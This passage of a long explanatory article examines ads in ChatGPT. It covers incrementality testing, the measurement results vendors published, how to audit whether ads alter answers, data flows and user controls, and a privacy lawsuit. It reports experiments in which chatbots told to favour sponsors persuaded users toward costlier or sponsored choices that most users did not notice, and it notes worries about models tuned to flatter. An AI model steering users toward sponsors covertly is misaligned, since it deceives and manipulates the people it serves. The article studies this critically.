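- Cost per incremental conversion: $15,000 ÷ 100 = $150

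If the shop makes $120 on each sale before advertising, the ads brought in $12,000 of extra profit but cost $15,000, even though the first figure suggests a healthy profit. At least 200 of the 300 attributed conversions would have happened without the ads, and more would have if OpenAI didn't attribute some of the 100 extra sales.

Simpler comparisons would have given the shop the wrong answer. Comparing the ad regions with their own previous month gives 200 extra sales, because it counts the general rise as an effect of the ads. Comparing the two groups of regions during the test gives 320, because the ad regions were bigger to begin with. SegmentStream's *Incrementality Testing* describes this second error as common when marketers run such tests by hand.

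The estimate depends on how accurate the prediction of 1,100 sales is. If predictions for this shop are typically wrong by 5%, or 55 sales either way, the ads may have caused anything from 45 sales at $333 each to 155 sales at $97 each. If they are typically wrong by 10%, the test can't show that the ads caused any sales. Real tests therefore use many regions and a long sales history, and the advertiser has to keep its other advertising steady in both groups.

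### The results OpenAI published in October

Advertisers can use LiveRamp, Hightouch or Tealium to pass conversion data to OpenAI. Triple Whale, Northbeam and Rockerbox attribute sales across several advertising platforms, which can stop more than one platform from counting the same order but doesn't show that any ad caused it. OpenAI is also working with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic on regional experiments. Advertisers usually connect one of these services with a key from Ads Manager, and some services also need their own tracking tags in the ad's link, according to OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations*.

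On 5 October, OpenAI published results from three of these companies. All three sell measurement of ChatGPT ads, so they gain customers if more businesses buy the ads.

Rockerbox, a DoubleVerify company, reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per attributed customer through ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. The figure compares two attributed costs and does not come from an experiment. Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, questioned the undisclosed method and the missing baseline. It is also unclear how many customers the figure covers, or how much of the search average comes from people who searched for WeightWatchers by name.

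Suppose search cost $100 per attributed customer and ChatGPT ads cost $84.70. If 70% of the search customers and 50% of the ChatGPT customers were incremental, the cost per incremental customer would be $143 for search and $169 for ChatGPT ads, so search would be cheaper. Different shares could instead widen ChatGPT's cost advantage. WeightWatchers was already a DoubleVerify showcase customer. In May 2025, Rockerbox (2025) credited its own data and another DoubleVerify product with cutting WeightWatchers' cost per customer by 39% in an eight-week test.

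The result for Dose, a wellness brand, is better evidence because it concerns lift. WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in purchases, and 67% of the incremental purchases came from new customers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. The test was probably regional, since WorkMagic is exploring that kind of test with OpenAI. The announcement doesn't include the size of the increase or its cost. "Statistically significant" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, but an ad can produce a significant increase and still lose money. If 67% of the furniture shop's 100 extra sales had come from new customers, each new customer would have cost $224. WorkMagic says its work with OpenAI is part of an effort to give marketers an "unbiased view" of their ads, and publishing the cost per incremental purchase would help it do that.

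Triple Whale reported that 93% of the visitors Portland Leather got from ChatGPT ads were new. To judge whether the ads worked, Portland Leather would also need to know what share of visitors from its other ads were new, and how many of the ChatGPT visitors bought something. Some of the "new" visitors may be existing customers on a different phone. The figure mostly benefits Triple Whale, which had announced its ChatGPT integration about two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Integration and Sonar Optimize* (2026).

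OpenAI's own case studies have similar gaps. In *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, the software company Stream reports a return of about two dollars for each dollar of advertising. The figure comes from two months of its internal data, with about $10,000 spent per test group, so a few business contracts could account for the whole return.

### Less favourable results

Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that most US advertisers in one dataset had no sales from their ChatGPT ad visits. The average of $0.89 per visit mentioned earlier is therefore a poor forecast for any one shop. Some of those without sales may have had too few visitors. If 1% of visitors buy, a shop with 50 visits has about a 60% chance of selling nothing.

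At the end of August, MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reported that many advertising agencies were also not getting the results they had expected. GrowthLine Marketing, a New York agency, told Localogy that a client's campaign had cost $2,550 per lead (a potential customer who got in touch). Many visitors left the site quickly. The agency admits that its sample is small, and with so few leads, one or two more could have cut the cost per lead sharply.

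The company that owns BestMoney had a better experience. By November, ChatGPT ads were bringing in more than 1% of its finance conversions. This shows the ads can produce conversions for a large advertiser, but whether 1% is good depends on how much of the company's advertising budget went to them.

These results also rely on attribution, so they could understate or overstate what the ads achieved. In *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, Osmundson (2026) advises advertisers to use qualified leads and sales to decide whether to keep spending, because cheap clicks and comparisons with Google Search can mislead.

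### Comparing creative enhancements on and off

Comparing results from before and after 30 October is a poor test of creative enhancements. Christmas shopping began in the same period, and spending can fluctuate anyway during the beta. Two campaigns running side by side may reach different people, but giving each its own regions avoids much of that problem:

1. Choose two groups of regions with similar past sales, and decide in advance how long the test will run and what result would change your mind.
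2. Make two copies of the campaign with the same ads, context hints, bids and budgets. Turn creative enhancements on in one and off in the other, using each campaign's own setting.
3. Target each copy at one group of regions. Put the campaign's ID in the tracking tags, and check that the tags survive when the system changes a link.
4. Run both for four weeks, then swap the regions and run them for another four. Leave out the first week after the swap, when people who clicked earlier may still be buying, and the first week of the test, to keep the periods equal.
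5. Compare total sales by delivery address, from the shop's own records. Use Ads Manager for the spending.

Suppose the shoe retailer gets these orders:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Northern regions | 130 (on) | 120 (off) |
| Southern regions | 100 (off) | 110 (on) |

In the first period, the regions with creative enhancements had 30% more orders. After the swap, the totals are 240 orders with the setting on and 220 with it off, a 9% difference. Most of the original gap was because the north buys more boots. With totals of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 or more orders about a third of the time, so the retailer still couldn't be confident that the setting helped.

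The retailer should also compare the costs. At $40 profit per order, 20 extra orders are worth $800. If the campaign with the setting on spent $1,000 more, the retailer was $200 worse off with it on, even assuming the extra orders were real.

This test compares two kinds of advertising, so it can't show whether either is better than no advertising. Measuring that requires a third group of regions without ads. Retailers that use product feeds can't run the test within one country, because new feed campaigns can target only whole countries.

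### What Ads Manager leaves out

Ads Manager breaks results down by device, country and platform, but not by region within a country, so a regional test needs separate campaigns and the shop's own sales records. It also doesn't break down results within a single ad. If the system writes ten versions of one headline, the advertiser sees only their combined result and can't tell which version brought in the orders.

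When Improvado checked in August, Ads Manager had no figures for age, gender, reach or frequency. Reach is the number of different people who saw an ad, and frequency is how often each person saw it. Without reach and frequency, the bakery can't tell whether 20,000 impressions came from 20,000 people who saw its ad once or 2,000 who saw it ten times. OpenAI announced more audience metrics in late November, which may fill some of these gaps.

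Advertisers can't see the conversations either, so the shoe retailer can't check whether a week of disappointing results came from poor matching, a misleading headline or people who never wanted boots.

Improvado also found no built-in lift test and no outside check of OpenAI's counts. The pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS cover the suitability of the conversations, not the number of clicks or conversions. Advertisers can compare OpenAI's figures with Google Analytics, but the two can differ without either being wrong, because they use different attribution rules and lose track of different visitors. The shop's own order records are a more reliable measure of sales.

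## Checking whether ads change ChatGPT's answers

Suppose ChatGPT recommends the shoe retailer's boots to the woman in Santiago, and the retailer's ad appears underneath. She might reasonably wonder whether the retailer paid for both. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but it could keep that promise in one sense and break it in another. The promise covers at least three claims:

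- Advertisers can't pay to change an answer.
- The model that writes the answer doesn't see the ads.
- OpenAI doesn't train or adjust ChatGPT to give answers that leave more room for ads. It could do this by making ChatGPT ask more follow-up questions, turn conversations towards shopping, or name fewer brands so that companies have to pay to be seen.

### What the separate ad system supports

EconoTimes reported that the ad system has its own models and code, which is good support for the claim that the answering model doesn't see the ads. The model does see an ad if a user shares it through "Ask ChatGPT".

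The design also makes it harder to buy an answer, because a bid affects only the auction for the ad space below the answer. But money can still influence answers outside the ad auction. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's content-licensing deals with Reddit and the publisher Axel Springer affect which sources ChatGPT can draw on.

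Even if the ad system and the answering model are separate, OpenAI could train the model to favor the kinds of answers that bring in ad revenue, because training happens before any conversation starts. Users can't check this without access to the training data, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how separate the systems are.

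### How an outsider could test the answers

The simplest test compares accounts with and without ads:

1. Write a few hundred shopping questions. The search marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on about a quarter of commercial queries, according to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. Other topics would produce far fewer.
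2. Open new Free accounts in one city and switch a random half of them to the ads-free version. Plus accounts are a poor comparison because subscribers may get a different model.
3. Ask each question many times in both groups, over the same hours, with a new chat each time and memory turned off.
4. Count how often ChatGPT names each brand and how often it recommends it. Whoever does the counting shouldn't know which group an answer came from.

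The comparison should be between the two groups of accounts, rather than between answers with and without an ad. The ad system chooses ads based on the conversation, so an answer about hiking boots may lead to an ad for hiking boots. A brand could therefore appear in both the answer and the ad even if the ad had no effect on the answer.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's recommendations vary so much on their own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to the logged-out version of ChatGPT three times each. For each pair of answers to the same question, they divided the number of products in both answers by the number in either, and the average was 0.178. If each answer lists five products, that is only one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, someone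 who asks once with ads and once without will usually get different recommendations, even if the ads have no effect.

If a brand appears in 20% of answers without ads, a researcher would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. That is 110 questions asked ten times each.

Ad-free answers would be much easier to collect through OpenAI's API, the connection software developers use, but those answers are not a fair comparison. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and the API moments apart, the two answers shared an average of only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources.

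To find out whether advertisers get better treatment, a researcher would have to track brands as they start buying ads. Suppose a boot brand appears in 20% of answers before its first campaign and 26% afterwards. If similar brands that bought no ads rose from 18% to 23% over the same period, advertising might explain only about one percentage point of the boot brand's six-point increase.

Even that might have another cause. Companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and the launch also brings reviews. *The Popular Get More Popular*, a 2026 audit of AI search, traced 30,006 brand mentions to the web pages behind them. For 29.1% of the mentions by OpenAI's model, the brand's name was only on other companies' pages, which suggests how much outside coverage such as reviews could matter. OpenAI also forbids advertisers from blocking OAI-SearchBot, which also finds pages for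 ChatGPT's search. A shop that unblocks it to qualify for ads may start appearing in answers for that reason alone. An advertising agency with 40 clients could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which clients start advertising this month and which start in three months.

Neither test would show whether OpenAI had tuned the model to suit advertising, because accounts with and without ads could be using the same tuned model.

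### What the audits of 2026 covered

No audit published in 2026 appears to have run either test. The largest study of the ads themselves is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa. Communicate Online summarised it in August in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers used 91 simulated accounts and 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

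The researchers found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", which supports OpenAI's promise about labelling and layout. However, they were studying who sees ads and which companies buy them, not whether the answers changed. If they kept the text of the answers, they or others could use it as a baseline for later tests.

KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), an article by marketers on ads in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, reports that 88% of advertisers are not cited in the answer they paid to appear beside. Buying an ad therefore doesn't guarantee a citation, but it could still make one more likely, because nobody knows how often the other 12% would have been cited if they hadn't advertised.

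An audit that counts only citations can also miss mentions of companies. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) put 16 questions to ChatGPT ten times each. Four of the questions never produced a citation, but ChatGPT named one company 30 times and another 28 times in the 40 answers to those questions.

### Seer Interactive's 46 days

The best-known claim that advertising changed ChatGPT's answers comes from *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. The study covers 206,412 responses about 43 brands, collected from 14 November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seer measured the number of citations per response and visibility, which appears to be the share of responses that mention a tracked brand.

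| Period | Visibility | Seer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14–30 November | 41.3% | Normal operation |
| December | 46.2% | OpenAI was testing changes |
| 1–15 January | 43.7% | OpenAI was re-ranking brands |
| 16 January, the day OpenAI announced ads | 45.98% | Possibly a "showcase" to limit the backlash |
| After the announcement | 37.3% | The new normal |

Citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 around 1 December, 46 days before the announcement. Seer concluded that OpenAI had been secretly preparing ChatGPT for ads and had made it harder for brands to appear in answers so that they would pay for space.

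The rise in citations is large and probably real, but it may have nothing to do with the announcement that followed. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT in other ways at the time. In early December, users complained about shopping links to the retailer Target that looked like ads. Gizmodo explained that they weren't ads, and that Target had recently announced a connection between ChatGPT and its online store. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Seer's baseline is only 17 days long and includes Black Friday, so seasonal changes on the web could have affected the comparison too.

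The mix of questions may also have changed. Seer reports that questions asking for advice grew by 31% and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT was favouring commercial topics. But ChatGPT doesn't choose the questions a tracking tool sends it. If the tracked questions became more commercial, or Seer's software classified them differently, visibility and citations could both have changed even if ChatGPT didn't. Seer doesn't say whether it asked the same questions throughout.

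Seer's evidence that brands lost visibility is even weaker. It reports that 24 of the 43 brands (55.8%) lost visibility before the announcement. If each brand had been equally likely to go up or down, 24 or more would have fallen about 27% of the time. Seer also reports an average fall of 4.2 percentage points before the announcement, but its timeline shows higher visibility in early January than in November. Both could be right if Seer weighted the brands differently in each, but it doesn't explain the difference.

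Seer also reads a rise in December, a fall in January and a one-day jump on 16 January all as signs of the same plan, so it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against this interpretation. No company was buying ChatGPT ads during those 69 days, so the data can't show whether OpenAI favours its advertisers. Seer has a commercial interest in the story too, since it ends the article by selling the visibility tracking that produced the data.

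A later coincidence has the same weakness, although the two events were closer together. On 7 May 2026, the traffic ChatGPT sends to other websites jumped by 157% overnight, and more of the clicks went to brands' homepages. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, notes that a step in the ad rollout happened the same day. OpenAI may well have wanted to show companies that ChatGPT could send them customers. But connecting the change to ad sales would require evidence that advertisers gained more than similar brands that bought no ads.

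### Experiments with chatbots that do favour sponsors

Researchers have built chatbots that work ads into their answers, which OpenAI promises not to do. In an early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024, first called *GenAI Advertising*), Tang, Sun and their co-authors gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one that included personalised product mentions in its answers, or one that included and labelled them. People struggled to notice the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and less trustworthy.

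The study measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they chose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices in two experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant picked a real book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

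| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

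The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants. Most participants noticed no bias and so scored zero. Even when the chatbot openly pushed books without labels, only 22.3% reported a bias.

Persuasion had a large effect, and labels did little to reduce it. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be chance. When the researchers offered people a dollar instead of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower.

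The row with neutral descriptions is the most relevant to ChatGPT's current ads. There, moving from a search page to a chatbot raised sponsored choices by only 4.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The danger seems to come more from a chatbot arguing for the sponsor than from a sponsored product appearing near its advice.

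Many models will favour a sponsor if their operator asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, with a mild instruction to favour the sponsor. Eighteen recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in about half and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

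A user can counter this kind of steering by adding one sentence that asks for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up test of 12 models, this request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The woman in Santiago could do the same when shopping for boots, whether or not she suspects steering, because a table makes it harder to leave out the cheaper pair.

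In all these experiments, the chatbot favoured the sponsor in its answer because the researchers had instructed it to. In ChatGPT, the ad is a labelled card below an answer that a separate model has written. The experiments therefore show what could happen if OpenAI broke its promise, and that most users wouldn't notice, but they can't show that ChatGPT's answers are biased.

Sponsored Agents are closer to the experiments, because the business's own AI agent talks to the customer. OpenAI labels those conversations, but Salvi and colleagues found that more than half of people followed a chatbot's sales pitch despite a label and a warning. The participants in that experiment were using what looked like a general shopping assistant, though, whereas someone who opens a hotel's agent knows whose agent it is. In April, before OpenAI announced the format, The Next Web (2026) warned that conversational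 ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more than anything Google or Meta had tried.

### What surveys of trust can tell us

Most people seem willing to accept ads in return for free access to AI chatbots, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, which draws on the research company's consumer panel. The panellists disliked ads that are hard to tell apart from helpful information, and didn't want companies to use or sell their data without permission. But people don't always leave a service when it does something they dislike.

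A chatbot could become more biased while its trust scores held steady or improved. In the 2024 experiment, people preferred the answers that contained hidden ads. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, even when the chatbot was steering them. OpenAI's March claim about its trust measures would therefore not be evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of ads, even if it included figures.

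Trust can also fall without good reason. In December 2025, OpenAI lost some of a Plus subscriber's trust over Target links it hadn't sold as ads. The subscriber, whose plan has no ads, had been asking about Windows encryption and was one of the people who complained about the links.

### The argument from incentives

The best-known critic of the ads is Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI. She resigned on 9 February, the day the US test began, and explained why in a New York Times essay two days later (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*).

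Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worries about later versions. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook as a precedent because it promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then dropped or weakened those commitments as its advertising business grew.

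She also thought the erosion might have started. OpenAI's principles say that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but she cited reports that it optimises for the number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. Both can be true, because a company can ignore how long each visit lasts and still train a model to bring people back every day, which gives it more chances to show ads.

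*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay published in June by the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues more bluntly that advertisers are a second group of customers with more money than the users. The developer therefore gradually stops improving the product for users and starts shaping them to suit advertisers, according to the essay.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Hitzig directly. The company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have defended ads more generally as a way to pay for free and cheap access to AI. In its February announcement, OpenAI said that independent answers were among the things that "will always remain true". It also has a commercial reason to keep answers independent, since people might stop asking ChatGPT for recommendations if they thought advertisers could buy them.

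That reason depends on users being able to notice a change. If a model began recommending sponsors in every answer, journalists would find out within days. A slight preference for answers that lead to shopping would be much harder to detect, and the experiments suggest that few users would suspect it. Hitzig's argument is therefore most convincing about gradual tuning, which OpenAI's separate ad system does nothing to prevent. But she describes a pressure on OpenAI and doesn't show that the company has given in to it.

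The little evidence available on tuning doesn't point to a problem. If OpenAI were prolonging conversations to create more ad space, ChatGPT might ask unusually many follow-up questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT asked a follow-up question in 82% of answers that recommended products, compared with 94% for Google's Gemini and 97% for the AI summaries in Google Search. But they measured this only once, in September, and a better test would track the same questions over several years.

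Hitzig proposed alternatives to relying on OpenAI's promises. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. If OpenAI keeps the ads, an independent board could make binding decisions about which conversations the company uses for them and what counts as a significant change of policy. She also suggested putting users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative.

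European law may bring outside inspection sooner. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and lets researchers request data. An auditor with enough access could check whether ad revenue plays any part in how OpenAI rewards the model during training or chooses which version to release, which outsiders can't determine with any number of test accounts.

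## Checking what personal data the ads use

The woman in Santiago told ChatGPT that she has wide feet and less than $100 to spend on boots. OpenAI's ad system can use both facts to choose an ad, but OpenAI has promised not to share either with the shoe retailer. That promise covers only what OpenAI gives advertisers. Shops also send data to OpenAI, and OpenAI sends data to companies that help it advertise ChatGPT elsewhere.

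### What the system uses to choose an ad

Which personal data the ads use depends largely on whether ads personalization is on. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for users and, for the last two rows, its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August.

| Information | Personalization off | Personalization on |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Used | Used, including replies that ChatGPT has tailored to the user |
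| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Not used | Used if the separate "Past chats and memory" switch is on |
| Ads the user has viewed, clicked or hidden, and related topics | Not used | Used |
| Device type | Used | Used |
| Information from advertisers, such as purchases | Not listed | Used |

ChatGPT's memory complicates the first row. If ChatGPT remembers from June that the woman has wide feet, it may recommend wide fittings today even if she doesn't mention them. The ad system can use that reply when personalization is on, but presumably has to ignore the remembered part of the conversation when it's off. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained how the system does that.

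OpenAI launched ads without personalization in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and will ask users there before making their ads more personal, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. People elsewhere should check the setting themselves, because OpenAI's help page explains how to turn personalization off but doesn't give the default. The page's screenshot shows both switches on.

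The purchase data in the last row is easy to overlook, because the same help page describes ads as using "information that stays within ChatGPT". According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI first formally stated that it receives such data in its US policy of 30 April. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version of 18 May, gives the purpose as measuring and improving the effectiveness of ads. The European policy also includes showing people "more relevant ads". An order for boots could therefore affect which ads the buyer sees next, as well as appearing in the retailer's results. The help page's phrase makes sense as a promise about what leaves ChatGPT, but it leaves out the purchase data that OpenAI receives.

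### What passes between OpenAI, shops and other companies

| From | To | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advertiser | Total impressions, clicks, spending and conversions |
| User's browser, after a click | Advertiser | The page opened, its tracking tags, the IP address and device details |
| User | Advertiser | Any messages the user sends through the ad |
| Advertiser | OpenAI | Orders and other conversions, hashed contact details and hashed customer lists |
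| OpenAI | Its marketing partners | Cookie IDs, IP addresses, hashed email addresses or phone numbers, and basic facts such as whether someone has signed up |

OpenAI promises never to give advertisers a user's name, email address or IP address. But every website receives the IP address of a browser that opens it, and a retailer learns a customer's name when she orders. If the retailer has put the placeholder {ad_group_id} in its link, it can also connect her order to the ad group for multi-day hikes. This doesn't break OpenAI's promise, because the retailer gets the information through her click and her order.

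Advertisers can use customer lists to target their existing customers on ChatGPT. They upload hashed contact details, which OpenAI matches to user accounts. PPC Land reports that OpenAI blocks groups of fewer than 25,000 matched users, which makes it hard to use a list to single out one person.

Automatic advanced matching probably reaches people who never see the ads, because OpenAI's pixel has no obvious way to detect whether a shop's customer uses ChatGPT. The pixel could send OpenAI the hashed address of a Plus subscriber who buys boots, or of a customer who has never opened ChatGPT. The ad settings in ChatGPT don't control code on a shop's website. Refusing the shop's tracking cookies may help, provided the shop passes the refusal on to the pixel.

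The last row of the table covers OpenAI's ads for its own products, such as an ad for Pro that a social network might show to someone on the Free plan. OpenAI says on a separate help page that it shares identifiers for this purpose, but not conversations or uploaded files. Users can opt out under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy. Someone who opts out without logging in has to do it again in every browser.

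### What each control does not stop

The ad settings appear only for Free and Go users in places where ads are running or will start soon. Anyone who can't find them in the phone app should update it first.

| Aim | Steps | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| See why an ad appeared | Open the ad's three-dot menu and select "About this ad" | Any later ad |
| Dismiss an ad | Open the same menu and select "Hide ad", or "Report ad" to have OpenAI review it as well | Other ads |
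| Delete ad data | Settings, Ads controls, "Delete ads data" | The use of past chats, or the collection of new ad data |
| Turn personalization off | Settings, Ads controls, "Personalize ads" | Ads based on the current chat, language and general location |
| Stop ads drawing on old chats | Settings, Ads controls, "Past chats and memory" | Personalization based on ad history and topics |
| Remove ads from the Free plan | Settings, Ads controls, "Change plan to go ad-free", "Reduce message limits", then confirm | OpenAI's marketing on other sites, or shops' reports to OpenAI |
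| Pay for a plan without ads | Upgrade to Plus or Pro | The same marketing and reports |
| Have one chat without ads | Start a Temporary Chat | Ads in other chats |

When a user hides an ad, OpenAI can use that action to choose the next one if personalization is on. Hiding an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory, but a question asked through "Ask ChatGPT" becomes part of a chat, which ChatGPT may refer to later if the user's settings allow it.

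Deleting ad data also doesn't delete the chats and memories that ads can use. If the woman deletes her ad data on Monday, OpenAI stops using the record of her click on the boot ad and removes it from its servers within 30 days. But her conversation about Patagonia is still in her account, so the system could use it to show her another boot ad on Tuesday. To prevent that, she would also need to turn off "Past chats and memory". Deleting the old chat might not be enough, because ChatGPT may have saved "has wide feet" as a memory, which she would have to delete separately.

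The ad history is worth reading before she deletes it. OpenAI's February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, shows a screen that lists the ads a user has viewed, with the time and brand name. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) reported that a second tab, originally called Interests, started empty and filled as people interacted with ads and gave feedback. OpenAI now calls the tab's contents "topics". An unexpected topic there could explain a puzzling ad.

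Temporary Chats suit a single conversation that someone wants to keep out of their chat history, such as one about planning a surprise party. OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, unless it has to keep them longer for safety or legal reasons.

### Can a tailored link reveal part of a chat?

Creative enhancements may weaken OpenAI's privacy promise to ChatGPT users. If the system picks a landing page to suit a conversation, the advertiser can learn something about that conversation from the page the visitor lands on. This is an inference from how links work, and there is no documented case of it in ChatGPT.

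Suppose the shoe retailer links its ad to a page with all its boots, but OpenAI's system sends the woman to the page for wide boots instead. The retailer knows which link it supplied, so it can tell that the system changed the link and can guess why.

The guess could be quite good. Suppose 10% of the people who click the ad have told ChatGPT that they have wide feet, and the system sends 80% of them and 5% of everyone else to the page for wide boots. Out of 1,000 clicks, that page would get 80 people who had mentioned wide feet and 45 who hadn't. The chance that a visitor there had mentioned wide feet would be 64% (80 ÷ 125), compared with 10% for everyone who clicked. If the visitor then ordered, the retailer could attach that guess to a name and address.

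People might mind a travel company learning that they had just divorced, or a furniture shop learning that they were short of money because they arrived on its page about paying in instalments. OpenAI doesn't list divorce or money troubles among its sensitive topics, so its safeguards may not catch these cases.

A tailored headline reveals less to the advertiser. Ads Manager combines the results of all versions of an ad. The placeholders that PPC Land lists identify the account, campaign, ad group and ad, but not the wording. The retailer would learn which headline the woman saw only if she told it or if OpenAI added a version label to the link.

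Turning off creative enhancements doesn't fully remove the problem, because an advertiser can make its own ads very specific. If an ad group's only context hint is "people furnishing a flat after a break-up", a click from that group suggests what the visitor was discussing. The hint is weaker evidence than a tailored link, because OpenAI may also show the ad in other conversations.

Neither the user help page nor OpenAI's introduction for advertisers discusses this possibility. The introduction does confirm that tracking tags stay on a link when someone clicks it. OpenAI's promise that advertisers never receive users' chats could remain literally true, because a page address is not a chat.

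Researchers could test the inference with pairs of conversations that are identical except for one detail, such as wide feet. Each time an ad appears, they would copy its link and record the page it opens. If the detail regularly changes the page, the advertiser could infer it. The test would need many conversations. At the 7.3% rate estimated earlier for retail questions, 1,000 conversations would produce about 73 ads, and many of those would come from advertisers that had opted out or had only one suitable page.

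OpenAI could reduce the risk by sending people only to pages that it also uses for many different conversations. This limit would be similar to its minimum size for customer lists, and shops could still send people interested in boots to a page about boots.

### The California lawsuit over Meta and Google

On 13 May 2026, Amargo Couture, a California resident, sued OpenAI Global in the federal court for the Southern District of California. According to PPC Land, she alleges that OpenAI put Meta's Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics on ChatGPT.com, and that this code sent conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers to Meta and Google. The Facebook Pixel sends Meta data about what people do on other companies' websites, roughly as OpenAI's pixel does for OpenAI.

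Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances in 2025 and 2026. In her complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*, she alleges that OpenAI disclosed such queries to Meta and Google "in real time". She wants to represent everyone in the United States who entered a query on the site. The case is not about the ads in ChatGPT, and a win for her would not show that OpenAI gives chats to its advertisers.

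Couture's lawsuit is also easy to confuse with an earlier one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reported that Saje Lim made similar claims in the Northern District of California on 5 May. Lim dropped that case on the day Couture filed hers, according to the newsletter writer p4sc4l in *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Lim can sue again.

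OpenAI asked the court on 19 August to dismiss Couture's amended complaint. It argues that she is treating ordinary website analytics as eavesdropping, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). It also argues that she consented, because she uses ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, which all disclose their data practices. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that it tells users in its policies that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

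That argument seems to conflict with OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't share conversations with its marketing partners. The two are compatible if the third parties that receive prompts are service providers working for OpenAI, such as hosting companies. At this stage a court generally asks whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true, so OpenAI's motion doesn't admit those facts, and a ruling on it wouldn't settle whether any topics reached Meta or Google.

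The consent argument may be weaker for 2025. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's policy of 30 April 2026 was its first to explicitly describe sharing user information with marketing partners to target ads on other sites. For Couture's earlier conversations, OpenAI would have to rely on older wording or on Meta's and Google's terms.

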